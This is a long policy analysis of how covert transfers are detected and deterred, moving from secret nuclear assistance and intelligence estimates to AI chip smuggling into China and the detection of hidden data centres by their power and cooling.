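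Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution might work here if two intelligence services kept separate lists. Suppose that service A has found a transfers, service B has found b, and m are on both lists. If the services work independently, B should have found the same share of A's transfers as of all transfers, so the total is about

a × b / m.

If service A has found eight transfers, service B has found six, and four are on both lists, the two services know of 10 transfers and the estimated total is 12. If A has found six, B has found five, and only one is on both lists, they again know of 10, but the estimated total is 30. The less the lists overlap, the more transfers both services have probably missed.

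Allied services share tips and watch the same suspects, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also leaves out any kind of transfer that neither service can detect. Even so, governments could make this calculation from their classified files, and it would give them a better starting point than the public record does.

Court records have the same weakness as Kroenig's list. Starks, in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, built what he describes as the first large sample of illicit transfers of military, dual-use and commercial technology, using export violations that governments had published. He mapped the cases as networks to study how traffickers balance cost against secrecy. But a route may appear often in such data because traffickers favor it or only because customs officers watch it.

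Selection can also distort conclusions about the effects of help. When a country tests a nuclear weapon, investigators and historians look hard for anyone who helped it, but they have less reason to look into a programme that quietly failed. If another 12 states received secret help and never built a bomb, the success rate among recipients would be 12.5% instead of 25%. Help would then look less effective than Kroenig's figures suggest.

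### Errors in intelligence estimates

Researchers can also compare what intelligence services believed at the time with what they learned later. Montgomery, who found that the Khan network's customers benefited little from foreign help, did this for American estimates of 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s. Koch reports in *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article about Montgomery's research, that the United States overestimated nuclear capabilities in nine of the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery and Adam Mount published an article on such errors in 2014.

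Montgomery blamed policy for many of the mistakes. American warnings about North Korea, for example, became more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s. He told Koch that the claim of a large North Korean enrichment programme now looked dubious. That November, North Korea showed American visitors a hall of 2,000 centrifuges. The hall shows how soon a count of errors can go out of date, though it doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were right about the programme's size or timing.

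*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, found that the United States had overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. A writer for the political science website Good Authority used government archives to compare the accuracy of American, British, and East and West German intelligence, and notes past cases of both exaggerated alarm and surprise discoveries of weapons work.

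Any tally of these errors depends on what the researcher counts. An agency can be wrong about whether a programme exists, how far it has got, or when it will produce a bomb. A researcher can count each country once, as Montgomery does, or once for every report an agency wrote about it. Analysts who wrongly predict bombs in five countries and miss the progress of a sixth for 20 years could look alarmist if each country is counted once, but complacent if every report is counted. The *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* takes a stricter approach, grading each testable American assessment as correct or incorrect. It also examines several possible reasons for an improvement in accuracy over time.

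These counts all compare estimates of a recipient's programme with its actual progress. None of them measures how often analysts missed a transfer, because analysts can get the progress right without knowing who helped. Montgomery and Kroenig also disagree about which programmes had help. Montgomery told Koch that Iraq had "a lot of assistance" and still failed, while Kroenig lists it among states that received little sensitive assistance. Both descriptions are reasonable, because Iraq bought a great deal of equipment abroad, but most of it falls outside Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance.

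An intelligence service that tends to underestimate weakens deterrence by missing more transfers. Overestimating catches more of them but also weakens deterrence, because false alarms give other governments less reason to act on the service's next warning. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many governments demanded better evidence.

### What followed exposure

In several of the nuclear cases, the United States eventually had good evidence. The table compares what happened to the recipient with what happened to the supplier.

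| What came to light | Consequence for the recipient | Consequence for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| China's help to Pakistan's weapons programme, known to the United States by 1983 | American aid to Pakistan continued until 1990 | No public penalty |
| China's sale of ring magnets, 1996 | Pakistan kept the magnets | China promised not to repeat the sale and avoided sanctions |
| Khan's sales, 2003–2004 | Libya disarmed and the United States lifted most sanctions; Iran kept its programme and later faced UN sanctions | Pakistan pardoned Khan but confined him to his home until 2009; Pakistan's government faced no penalty |
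| North Korea's help to Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed the reactor | No separate penalty |

The United States' treatment of Pakistan in the 1980s is the clearest example of a government that had the evidence and chose not to act on it. The United States cut off most aid in 1979 because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington wanted Pakistan's help in arming the resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the law that required the cutoff, and a large aid package followed. From 1985 the president also had to certify every year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so until October 1990, when Soviet troops had already left Afghanistan. Bush refused that month, and most aid stopped.

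The suppliers benefited from similar calculations. In 1985, two years after State Department analysts became confident that China had helped Pakistan, the United States signed a civilian nuclear agreement with China, although Congress set conditions that prevented nuclear exports until 1998. In March 2004, weeks after Khan's confession, the United States announced that it would make Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally" because it needed help against al-Qaeda. In October 2008, six months after publishing its evidence about the Syrian reactor, the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism so that talks about North Korea's own nuclear programme would continue. Iklé had expected other policies to take priority over sanctions in this way.

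Individuals mostly escaped punishment as well. At a discussion hosted by Carnegie, the nuclear analyst David Albright said that few members of Khan's network had been punished, and even its leaders only lightly. Carnegie's summary adds that threats to hold supplier states accountable lack credibility, partly because those states often have nuclear weapons themselves.

The table covers four exposures and three supplier governments, since China appears twice. None of the exposures led to a serious penalty for the supplier, which suggests that r, the chance that exposure leads to punishment, was low. The chance of four exposures without a penalty would have been about 6% if r had been 50%, and about 41% if r had been 20%. Four cases can therefore rule out a high r fairly well but can't distinguish a low r from zero.

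The magnet sale had the largest visible effect on a supplier's policy. According to US officials, the Chinese government has since stopped taking part in nuclear transfers, but Chinese firms have not. China's recent entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its desire for American nuclear technology may also have contributed. The pledge may have changed the government's own conduct without making it control others strictly.

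Leaving a violation unpunished may also affect states that had no part in it. Using data on violations of the nuclear nonproliferation regime, Kaplow (2014) found strong support for the idea that a treaty's track record influences later compliance. He argues that members comply partly because they expect others to. If so, publicizing a transfer could do harm if no penalty follows, because other members would learn that a state cheated and went unpunished.

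### Threats that leave no record

These three suppliers may not be typical, however. All of them went ahead, perhaps because they expected lenient treatment. A government that abandoned a transfer because it expected severe punishment would not be in the table.

In the late 1970s the United States passed laws that made its threat of nonproliferation sanctions credible. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that sanctions have since failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes that were already under way, but that the threat of them has deterred other states from starting.

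Suppose that 20 governments consider a weapons programme. Fifteen depend heavily on American trade and aid, and drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The other five go ahead, and continue even after the United States imposes sanctions on them. A list of imposed sanctions would contain five failures and no successes, although the threat had worked on 15 of the 20 governments.

Nicholas Miller of Brown University set out to explain why nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. He also sought to explain why states that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain, and why South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure even though they had started programmes and faced serious military threats.

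Dependence on the United States could also have discouraged proliferation because many dependent states had American military protection and therefore less need for a bomb of their own. In two of Kroenig's three models that include alliances, states with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. A lack of interest can't explain why South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes, because both had felt insecure enough to begin them. Timing also complicates Miller's case, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gained members and supplier states tightened their export rules during the same years. Still, reviewers have mostly accepted his argument. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, published a roundtable on his later book in which Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions convincing.

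*The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) is less favourable to coercion. In data on weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012, cooperative policies that offered lasting peacetime commitments were the most effective way to get a state to reverse course. Coercion sometimes worked but often increased the risk of proliferation. The conflict with Miller is smaller than it seems, because the states in these data were already seeking weapons, and Miller would expect sanctions to do badly against them. But the threat that deters the other 15 governments in the example may also make determined states more determined.

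Miller studied possible recipients, so his result may not apply to suppliers. The closest supply-side example is the United Arab Emirates, where traders had handled many of Khan's orders. According to Carnegie, the country created its first export controls after the United States threatened to require licences for many more of its purchases of American goods. The threat worked without a public penalty, as Miller's theory would predict. However, it targeted weak regulation of private traders, not a government's own secret shipments.

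### Unwilling or deterred?

Kroenig's list contains only six supplier states over half a century. Either few other states wanted to give sensitive help, or others wanted to but feared the consequences.

Kroenig examined suppliers' motives in a second article, *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), and found that strategic circumstances explained their behaviour while economic motives did not. Kroenig (2010) explained the reasoning in a talk of the same name. A state that could invade the recipient rarely helps, because it has a lot to lose if the recipient gets a bomb. A state is more likely to help if it and the recipient share an enemy, as China and Pakistan did, and less likely if it relies on a superpower for its security, because helping would anger that superpower.

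The findings about relative power and shared enemies concern what a government wants. They suggest that most states would refuse to spread nuclear weapons even if nobody could find out. Only the finding about dependence supports deterrence, because it concerns what a government could lose by spreading them. That finding also matches Miller's result for recipients.

There are two reasons to be careful with the claim that money doesn't matter. First, Kroenig's definition excludes North Korea's help to Syria, which was apparently given for cash. Second, he counts Khan's sales as Pakistani state policy. At the Carnegie discussion, Albright argued that senior officials had supported the transfers to North Korea but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. If he is right, some of the data reflect Khan's business motives rather than the Pakistani government's.

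The order of events in Kroenig's list somewhat supports the idea that pressure works. France, Italy and West Germany, all American allies, were active suppliers until 1980. Every recipient that appears after that got its help from China or Pakistan, which were harder for Washington to pressure. But much of the allies' trade was public. France signed an open contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, so the United States didn't have to detect the deal before pressing France to drop it, which France did in 1978. The case shows that a supplier will give up a deal under enough pressure, but not whether the risk of discovery would have stopped a secret one.

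A simple formula shows why counts of known cases can't settle the matter. Let W be the number of transfers that governments would make if they had nothing to fear, D the share that the risk of exposure deters, and E the share of the rest that outsiders eventually discover. Then

known transfers = W × (1 − D) × E.

Ten known transfers are consistent with very different levels of deterrence. Governments might have wanted to make 20 transfers, with none deterred and half discovered. Or they might have wanted to make 200, with 150 deterred and one in five of the remaining 50 discovered.

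Better monitoring doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it should raise both D, the share of transfers deterred, and E, the share of the remaining transfers that become known. Suppose W, the number of transfers that would occur without deterrence, is 100. If D is 0.5 and E is 0.2, there are 50 transfers and 10 become known. If new satellites and sampling methods raise D to 0.8 and E to 0.5, there are 20 transfers and still 10 become known. A researcher who counted known cases would conclude that nothing had changed.

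Records of refused deals would be more informative. The Soviet Union and China both turned down Egypt's requests for sensitive nuclear help, which began in the 1960s. If their archives show officials discussing what would happen if the Americans found out, that would be direct evidence of deterrence. Records showing that officials worried only about a nuclear-armed Egypt would be evidence that they had no wish to help. The reason for one buyer's refusal is already known. South Africa turned down centrifuge designs offered by an associate of Khan in 1989 because, according to Carnegie, the government thought the price was too high.

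Researchers could also study what willing suppliers did when monitoring improved. A supplier that fears exposure should either stop or switch from equipment to drawings and training, which are harder to detect. A supplier that doesn't fear exposure should keep providing the same mix of equipment, drawings and training. This test also requires archives or insiders, because outsiders are most likely to miss the drawings.

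The best test of the two explanations would be a case in which what a supplier had to lose changed while its other interests stayed the same. Russia since 2022 comes fairly close. Western governments have already imposed most of the economic penalties available to them, so Russia now has less to lose from exposure, and it owes North Korea more than before. If fear of punishment used to hold it back, Russia should now be more willing to share nuclear weapons technology. If it still refuses, the more likely explanation is that it doesn't want a stronger nuclear power on its border.

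## AI chips: prosecutions and estimates of smuggling

Researchers have only a few dozen known cases of secret nuclear transfer to study. The smuggling of AI chips into China is a far larger trade. Sellers advertise online, brokers talk to reporters and American prosecutors publish court papers, so researchers have tried to estimate how much of the smuggling goes undetected. On the public evidence, it is diversion rather than covert transfer, because private traders run it and the supplying state prosecutes them.

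### The bulk of 100,000 chips

An H100 normally sits in a server with seven others, so 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers. At about 130 kg each, the servers weigh some 1,600 tonnes before packing. Moving them would take about a dozen flights by a large cargo aircraft or, going by weight alone, some 60 forty-foot shipping containers. In one American case, prosecutors cite an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. At that price, 12,500 servers would cost about $3.5 billion. By comparison, the ring magnets that China sold to Pakistan cost $70,000.

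Chips are easy to conceal, even in large numbers, because they travel as ordinary commerce, in which chips are often sold in one country and delivered to another. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, but companies there use only 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

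Inspecting the goods wouldn't reveal smuggling either, because a server bound for a Malaysian cloud company is identical to one bound for China. Only the destination makes the shipment illegal. Sixty containers would be hard to find among the tens of millions that pass through Singapore's port each year, and a smuggler doesn't need to send them together.

### What exposed the American cases

Operation Gatekeeper produced what the local US attorney called the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Alan Hao Hsu's inactive Texas company, Hao Global, began buying chips in October 2024. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s (a later Nvidia chip with more memory) by May 2025. They used false shipping papers, and more than $50 million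 in funding came from China. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. That December, the department announced charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, over related shipments.

Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes how investigators detected the smuggling. Hsu's first chips left for Singapore in November 2024 and went on to Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. In May, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse put a fake company's labels on Nvidia chips, allegedly for Gong. Agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day.

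Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors also said law enforcement had kept roughly $100 million worth from leaving. If both figures are right, the government stopped about two thirds of the scheme by value. It made its first seizure within about four months.

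In another case, the seller became suspicious before it delivered anything. According to the Justice Department, three people began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. That October they ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for about $170 million, and in January 2024 they paid more than $20 million in advance. During a compliance review, the seller noticed that an email thread included a man from a Chinese company but nobody from the supposed Thai buyer, according to the official account reproduced in Townhall's *Donald Trump Understands Real Power* (2026). Nvidia says in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the group never received any of its chips. Prosecutors did not bring charges until March 2026.

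A much larger scheme allegedly got past such checks. Also in March 2026, prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and broker Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert the server maker's products to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

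The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive auditors. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers there in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Some of the replicas were displayed again for a Commerce Department inspection that December, but surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and others preparing them. Counting the servers was an inadequate check, because a replica can pass for a working server until someone tries to switch it on.

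The scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, so it had run for about two years by the time of the inspections. Prosecutors have not said publicly what first made them suspicious. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in the autumn of 2026, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said the alleged conduct violated its policies, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026).

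In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, owner of a California company called Earthmade Computer, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Two Malaysian shipping companies allegedly paid him over $176 million, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. Payments that large leave considerable evidence, but the arrest still came about two years after the alleged shipments. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* adds that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government. If so, a state bought diverted chips, though the United States would still not be a party to the transfer.

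| Case | Amount | What exposed it | Time from start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (Gatekeeper) | $160 million exported or attempted | Stopped shipment | About 4 months | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company |
| Order in Thai companies' names | $170 million ordered | Seller's compliance review | About 8 months, before delivery | Three people charged |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | First lead not public; later inspections and camera footage | About 2 years | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
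| Earthmade | Over $300 million alleged | Not public | 2 to 3 years until the arrest | One person charged |

Smaller cases also came to light through ordinary records. The Justice Department announced charges over chips worth tens of millions of dollars (*Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*). It said investigators had export records of at least 21 shipments and messages on the defendants' phones about sending chips through Malaysia. In Florida, four people face charges over a supposed property firm that exported 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, before agents stopped it from exporting 50 H200s (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*).

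Evidence good enough for an arrest may still fail in court. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five federal cases, and a judge has excluded key evidence in one of them.

The largest unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia had found servers for only about 86,000 at its sites. The 50,000 missing chips are not necessarily in China. Megaspeed denies diverting any, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), and it faces no charges. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025, and American officials checked Megaspeed's chips that June.

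The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that Nvidia's chief executive told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted any and said it had no proof against Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after failed attempts to inspect some shipments, and that the Justice Department is investigating. American officials say that a former Megaspeed executive had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Nobody has proved this publicly, and such contact would not show that the Chinese state directed any smuggling.

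### Estimates of the total

The Center for a New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. Researchers at CNAS, a Washington think tank, modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers and send them on. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large quantities from manufacturers and forwarding a portion. The researchers gave each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of their orders, a range of plausible values, based on press reports where possible. They then drew values at random many times and calculated a total for each draw. The median total was about 140,000 chips, with results from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

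CNAS also looked directly at the Chinese market and found 132 listings for controlled chips on three online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have or chips that another seller is also advertising.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that smuggled AI chips totalled 660,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median would be about a third of China's computing capacity. It corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, because many were B200s, a newer model that counts as more than one H100. At eight chips and 130 kg per server, smugglers would have moved about ten tonnes a day for two years.

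Epoch AI reached this figure from two directions. The first was to add up alleged diversions outside China, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjust the sum for false reports and undiscovered cases. A rough version of the calculation shows how this works. Suppose that three quarters of the alleged Super Micro total and half of the alleged Megaspeed total really reached China. That leaves about 190,000. If 80% of the reporting is accurate and outsiders have seen a quarter of all diversion, the total is

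190,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000. The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that outsiders have seen. At 10% the same sum gives about 1.5 million, and at 80% it gives 190,000. Nobody has measured this share for chips. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25% partly because researchers have estimated detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

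Epoch AI's second approach was to estimate sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years together.

The two results are close, but neither is precise enough for their agreement to be strong evidence that either is right. The published estimates are also not independent. Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure to reach an estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

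The method for counting fish in a lake, which compares two lists, shows how little is certain. Epoch AI's list of diversions covers about 157,000 chips and its list of resales about 33,300, and about 9,300 are known to be on both. The formula then gives

157,000 × 33,300 / 9,300 ≈ 560,000 chips.

However, a single Financial Times investigation found about 24,000 of the resold chips, and nobody knows how many of those came from the Super Micro scheme. If all of them did, the overlap would be 33,300 and the total would be only 157,000. The lists also aren't independent, because in the shared cases the same reporters usually found both the diversion and the resale.

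### Documented is not the same as intercepted

Epoch AI rounds the documented cases up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. This suggests that outsiders have documented about 45% of the smuggling, based on the median estimate of 660,000. The share is only 19% at the top of the estimated range. The documented amount slightly exceeds the bottom of the range, which is possible because some of the allegations may be false.

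"Documented" is also a weak standard. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, the only admitted quantity in its list was the 1,776 chips that Hsu's plea agreement says reached China, or 0.6% of the total. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the documented amount. Sun's later plea strengthens the Super Micro case, but the $510 million in diversions that prosecutors specify comes to only about 29,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate.

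Epoch AI left out attempts that it knew had failed, so the 45% is a share of chips that had probably arrived, not the share that authorities stopped. It points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. Finding those shipments helps prosecutors and statisticians, but it happens after the buyer has received the chips.

The public record allows only a crude estimate of the interception rate, the share of chips stopped out of all those smugglers tried to move. Goods seized or held back in Operation Gatekeeper were worth perhaps $150 million, and the failed order in the names of Thai companies was worth $170 million. If servers cost what they did in the Earthmade case and hold eight chips each, the combined $320 million would buy about 9,000 chips, or 1% to 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate. The true rate is probably higher, because sellers turn away suspicious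 buyers without telling anyone and governments don't publish every seizure. Even if it were five times higher, more than 90% of chips would still get through.

### Support, profits and penalties

Nvidia told AP that diverting its chips was "a losing proposition across the board", because it provides no service or support for diverted systems. A spokesman added that data centres are so large and complex that smuggling is difficult and risky (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

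Chinese buyers have paid well above the original price for smuggled servers, although the lack of support from Nvidia must make them less useful, since large systems often need repairs. Epoch AI lists one order originally worth about $50 million that sold for $103 million, and another worth $180 million that sold for $230 million. Buyers would be unlikely to pay such premiums if they expected the machines to fail without Nvidia's help.

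Those margins are also the gain that a penalty has to outweigh. The Justice Department says Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain. By the earlier formula for a cheat who keeps the gain, the maximum fine deters a profit-seeking company only if it has a more than 50% chance of being punished. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate is about half that, and detection doesn't always lead to punishment. A shell company can also escape a fine by having nothing to pay it with. The US attorney said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources".

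The threat of prison may deter individuals more. The main export offence carries up to 20 years, but sentences can be much lighter. In June 2026, a California court imposed a sentence of one year and one day (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*), though one case is too few to establish a pattern.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is mainly responsible for enforcement. CNAS puts the bureau's 2025 budget at $191 million and notes that its enforcement budget had shrunk after inflation while its duties grew. The bureau had about $55 million a year for export enforcement, while the smugglers in three reported cases had probably made $140 million in profit. The White House asked Congress for a total budget of $313 million for 2026. More money would pay for more inspections, but the warehouse full of replicas suggests that the quality of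 inspections matters as much as the number.

Manufacturers could do more, since they know their customers better than customs officers do. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has since created new compliance posts and is developing software to detect diversion. The government has also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments.

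### What may lawfully go to China

The amount of smuggling also depends on what the law forbids, and the United States has changed its rules repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required for the most advanced AI chips sent to China |
| October 2023 | Controls extended to more chips |
| April 2025 | Licences also required for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules |
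| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of the revenue going to the US government; China then restricts imports |
| December 2025 | H200 sales to China allowed |
| November 2026 | Licences required for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil; limits on remote access |

President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China on the same day that the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, as The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out. Two months earlier, Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling H200s, which China can now receive in limited numbers under licence. Because the amount of smuggling depends on what the rules prohibit, changes in it are a poor measure of enforcement. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled in H100-equivalents between 2024 and 2025, but partly attributes the increase to tighter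 rules, which gave buyers more reason to smuggle. The Financial Times found that over $1 billion worth of chips had entered China between April and July 2025, when H20 sales were suspended.

Until recently, Chinese companies could also use chips without smuggling them, by renting them in another country. Export controls applied to the hardware, so a company in Beijing could generally use a data centre in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Neither smuggling estimate includes remote access.

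The November rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre that will give Chinese-owned companies more capacity than about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains. The limit also covers linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Operators must investigate who owns their customers. ANI's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* adds that US-headquartered companies don't need a licence for shipments to the five named countries if exporters report the shipments.

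Requiring licenses for shipments to those countries closes off a route many smugglers had used. An adviser to AI companies says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that most reported cases of the past two years involved Southeast Asia. That may partly reflect where investigators were looking. Smugglers can also move to countries not on the list.

### From one state's controls to a treaty

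All these figures come from a system in which one country makes the rules and others have no duty to enforce them. Prime Minister Wong said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, although it will help American officials with checks and act against firms that use Singapore to evade the rules. Selling the chips is not illegal in China. A treaty that the chip-making states enforced together could require customs officers in transit countries to stop shipments and require manufacturers to report every buyer. Private diversion would then probably fall well below its present level.

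Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, offers a small example of what a second enforcer can add. In August 2026 its prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They alleged that 74 of the servers had reached China, so the other 56, or 43%, apparently had not. That share is much higher than the 1% to 2% implied by the American record, but a single case with a known shipment will usually look better than a whole market in which most shipments are unknown.

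Joint enforcement would also make the remaining smuggling harder for outsiders to see. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 because Chinese dealers could advertise openly. If China joined a treaty and banned the trade, fewer people would sell smuggled chips, but those who did would stop advertising. Even an accurate detection rate for today's market could therefore be higher than the rate under a treaty.

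The American cases don't show how many treaty members would secretly supply an ally, or how often they would be caught. Hsu needed false papers, and Lui allegedly did too, because American officials could have stopped their shipments. A government that secretly helped an ally would have no such officials to deceive.

Chips already smuggled would complicate the first inventory under any treaty that limited computing capacity. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so inspectors could not use such estimates to tell whether China had left 100,000 chips out of a declaration of its stock.

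## Hidden data centres: detection tests and models

If inspectors suspect that a country has left 100,000 chips out of its declaration, they can look for the building where the chips are running instead of the shipment that delivered them. Running chips use power and give off heat.

Small sites give observers less to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked at what size each detection method stops working. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before a treaty's other two tasks, tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres.

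### Cooling and power

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. To remove that heat, its operators usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which satellites can photograph. The site can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

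In a country with a million smaller commercial buildings, the 3% with a cooling tower would number 30,000, so analysts also have to recognise the type of tower. Data centres of this size use tall arrays on the ground, while ordinary buildings tend to have compact units on the roof. This difference disappears for smaller data centres.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Ordinary users that look similar |
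|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units outside a 12-metre container | Millions of mid-size businesses |

Electricity records provide a second clue, because a data centre, unlike most offices, draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with an average capacity of 75 MW, several times what a 10,000-chip site needs. Monitors also need the power company's cooperation, and a state hiding a site can generate its own electricity.

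Other signals are weaker. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but this traffic stays inside the building, which the operator can disconnect from the internet. Sensors in the ground can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even in a tunnel. Because someone has to place them nearby, they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country.

More efficient chips will make a site of a given power more capable. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the capacity of one American data centre from satellite images, cooling equipment, regulatory filings and information about chips. The site now has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW for computing equipment. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by late 2028. The power needed per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44, so 10 MW would run nearly 23,000 of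 them. If analysts still can't recognise sites below 10 MW by then, the largest site they miss could have more than twice the computing capacity it could have today.

### A test on satellite images

The 10 MW limit is based partly on a test of a computer program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre in the test sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

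Four misses are weak evidence about small sites, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's detection limit could be anywhere in that range. A perfect score on large sites can overstate a program's ability. If a program found 20 out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in seven.

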